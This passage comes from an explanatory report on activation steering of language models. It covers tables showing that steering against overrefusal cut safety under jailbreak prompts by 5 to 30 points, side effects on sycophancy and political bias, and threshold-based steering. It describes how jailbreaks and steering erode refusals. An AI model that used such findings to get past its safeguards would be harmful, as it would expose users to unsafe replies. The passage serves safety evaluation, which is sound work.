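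The table shows the results of Goyal and Daumé adding the average difference between activations. The unfamiliar harmless requests come from a different dataset than the training examples. For the last column, they put 25 jailbreak prompts in front of 100 harmful requests. The safety scores come from another model that judged how harmful the replies were. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Complied with familiar harmless requests | Complied with unfamiliar harmless requests | Safety on harmful requests | Safety on harmful requests with a jailbreak |
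|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92 | 43 → 58 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84 → 94 | 52 → 86 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100 | 64 → 95 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 35 → 54 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

Steering reduced overrefusal on both familiar and unfamiliar requests, and in most cases it changed safety on plain harmful requests little. But safety under jailbreaks fell by 5 to 30 percentage points in all 20 combinations of model and method. An operator who tested only plain requests would have seen a clear improvement with little loss of safety, and would have missed the drop under jailbreaks, which was the largest effect.

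To explain this, Goyal and Daumé plotted the Qwen model's activations and found that harmful requests with a jailbreak lay close to harmless ones. They conclude that steering the model to comply with harmless requests also makes it more likely to comply with disguised harmful ones. This resembles the weak form, since a jailbreak makes the model more inclined to comply and steering then seems to increase that inclination.

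If the safety scores are treated as shares of safe replies, a uniform shift in log-odds roughly fits the two Llama models but fits Qwen and Gemma badly. Steering lowered the log-odds of a safe reply in Llama 3.1 8B by 0.9 on plain harmful requests and by 1.2 on jailbroken ones, and in Llama 3.2 3B by 1.0 and 1.2. The Llama models' jailbreak results may therefore look so much worse mainly because, before steering, their replies to jailbroken requests were closer to an even split between safe and unsafe. In Qwen, steering lowered the log-odds by 0.2 on plain requests and by 0.65 on jailbroken ones. In Gemma, it raised them by 0.7 on plain requests but lowered them by 0.65 on jailbroken ones.

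The size of the harm matters more to an operator than its cause. Even a uniform shift would do the most damage, in percentage points, on prompts where the model was already close to evenly split between refusing and complying. The test sample should therefore include such prompts, even if they are rare in ordinary traffic. Attackers choose their prompts and can reuse a jailbreak that works, so a prompt that was rare in last month's logs may be common next month.

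Goyal and Daumé found a similar problem when they steered models to rely on the text in their prompts over what they learned in training. The models became more faithful to relevant text and still answered well when there was no text, but irrelevant or misleading text distracted them more often. A company whose assistant answers from its own documents could miss the problem if every test question came with the right document.

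In Braun and colleagues' summarization experiments, steering Llama 3.2 3B toward toxicity at moderate strengths had little effect when the prompt was a neutral request for a summary. Toxicity rose sharply at those strengths only when the prompt also encouraged it. This result fits the weak form, but a uniform shift could also produce it, as with the formatting rules. Either way, testing only neutral requests would have badly underestimated what the vector could do.

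### Side effects on other behaviours

Steering one behaviour may also change others that the operator didn't think to test. In *STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), researchers steered three small chat models to comply with harmful requests, to invent fewer facts or to show less bias. They then tested the models on 17 datasets covering areas such as sycophancy, moral judgement, political views and reasoning. They call the unintended changes entanglement and measure them as

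E = √[(1/n) Σ (steered score − unsteered score)²],

where the sum runs over the n datasets outside the area they were steering. Squaring means that an increase on one dataset can't cancel a decrease on another.

Steering changed two areas the most: social behaviours, such as sycophancy and encouraging users to keep chatting, and moral and political judgement. Entanglement in these areas peaked at above 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and around 5% in the other two models. Reasoning changed by less than 2% in every case. Some changes went in opposite directions in different models. Steering to reduce contradictions with the prompt made Gemma 2 2B choose left-leaning opinions more often but made Llama 3.1 8B choose them less often.

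Each model may have moved further toward its existing political lean, but the measure can't test this because each score is an average over a whole dataset. If amplification raised scores on the favourable questions and lowered them by the same amount on the unfavourable ones, the average wouldn't change and the dataset would add nothing to E. Low entanglement is therefore weak evidence that steering left another behaviour unchanged.

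Siu and colleagues compared three settings to see how these side effects could be limited. The standard setting discarded vectors that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions. The second removed this filter, and entanglement rose in most cases, often more than doubling. The third, based on CAST, also had no filter but steered only when the activation passed a threshold. For harmful requests, it kept the full effect of unfiltered steering and brought entanglement down close to the standard level.

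The threshold worked badly for bias, though. Siu and colleagues think this is because questions about bias look much like the ordinary instructions they used to set the threshold, so steering switched on too often. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B to contradict its prompt less, the threshold didn't stop the model from becoming more biased, less moral and more willing to answer harmful requests. A threshold is most promising when the prompts that need steering look clearly different from those that don't. The pharmacy's questions about drugs and supplements might be easy to tell apart by topic, but two supplement questions that the model is inclined to answer in opposite ways might not be.

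### Evidence from deployed systems

No known laboratory report describes activation steering in a deployed product and sorts the results by what the model was already inclined to do. Laboratories have mostly published research. In *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic shows how a model's replies changed as researchers adjusted features inside it, such as one for awareness of gender bias. One prompt asked the model to finish a sentence that began "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, the model offered several endings, some with a female nurse and some with a male one. Examples like this help readers see what a feature does, but they come from an experiment rather than a product's traffic.

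Goodfire, the company behind the Auto Steer tool, offered steering to outside developers. Ho (2024), in *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, presents the company's platform as a way for engineers to program a model's internals directly. This is the company's own promotion, not evidence of how the product performs in use. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), from the same month, was more cautious. Its method splits activations into separate features and adjusts those linked to refusal. It found that this reduced the model's abilities, and argued that researchers need to understand and address these losses before anyone can use such methods in practice.

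The commentator Goedecke gives two reasons why chatbots don't come with steering controls. Large laboratories can train a model to behave as they want, so they have little need to edit its activations while it runs. Most other people use these models through an interface that gives no access to the activations. This is one writer's opinion, but the second reason applies to any company that rents a closed model. Such a company can still steer the model by changing the system prompt.

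The same test procedure works for system prompts, except that the company compares different wordings instead of different multipliers. If the provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, the company can ask each question many times and count the answers, as Blandfort and colleagues did with their moral dilemmas. With 100 answers per question, the estimate for a behaviour with a probability of 0.2 would have a standard error of 4 percentage points. That is small enough to distinguish the pharmacy's two kinds of question and to see whether a new instruction made the behaviour more likely on one kind and less likely on the other.
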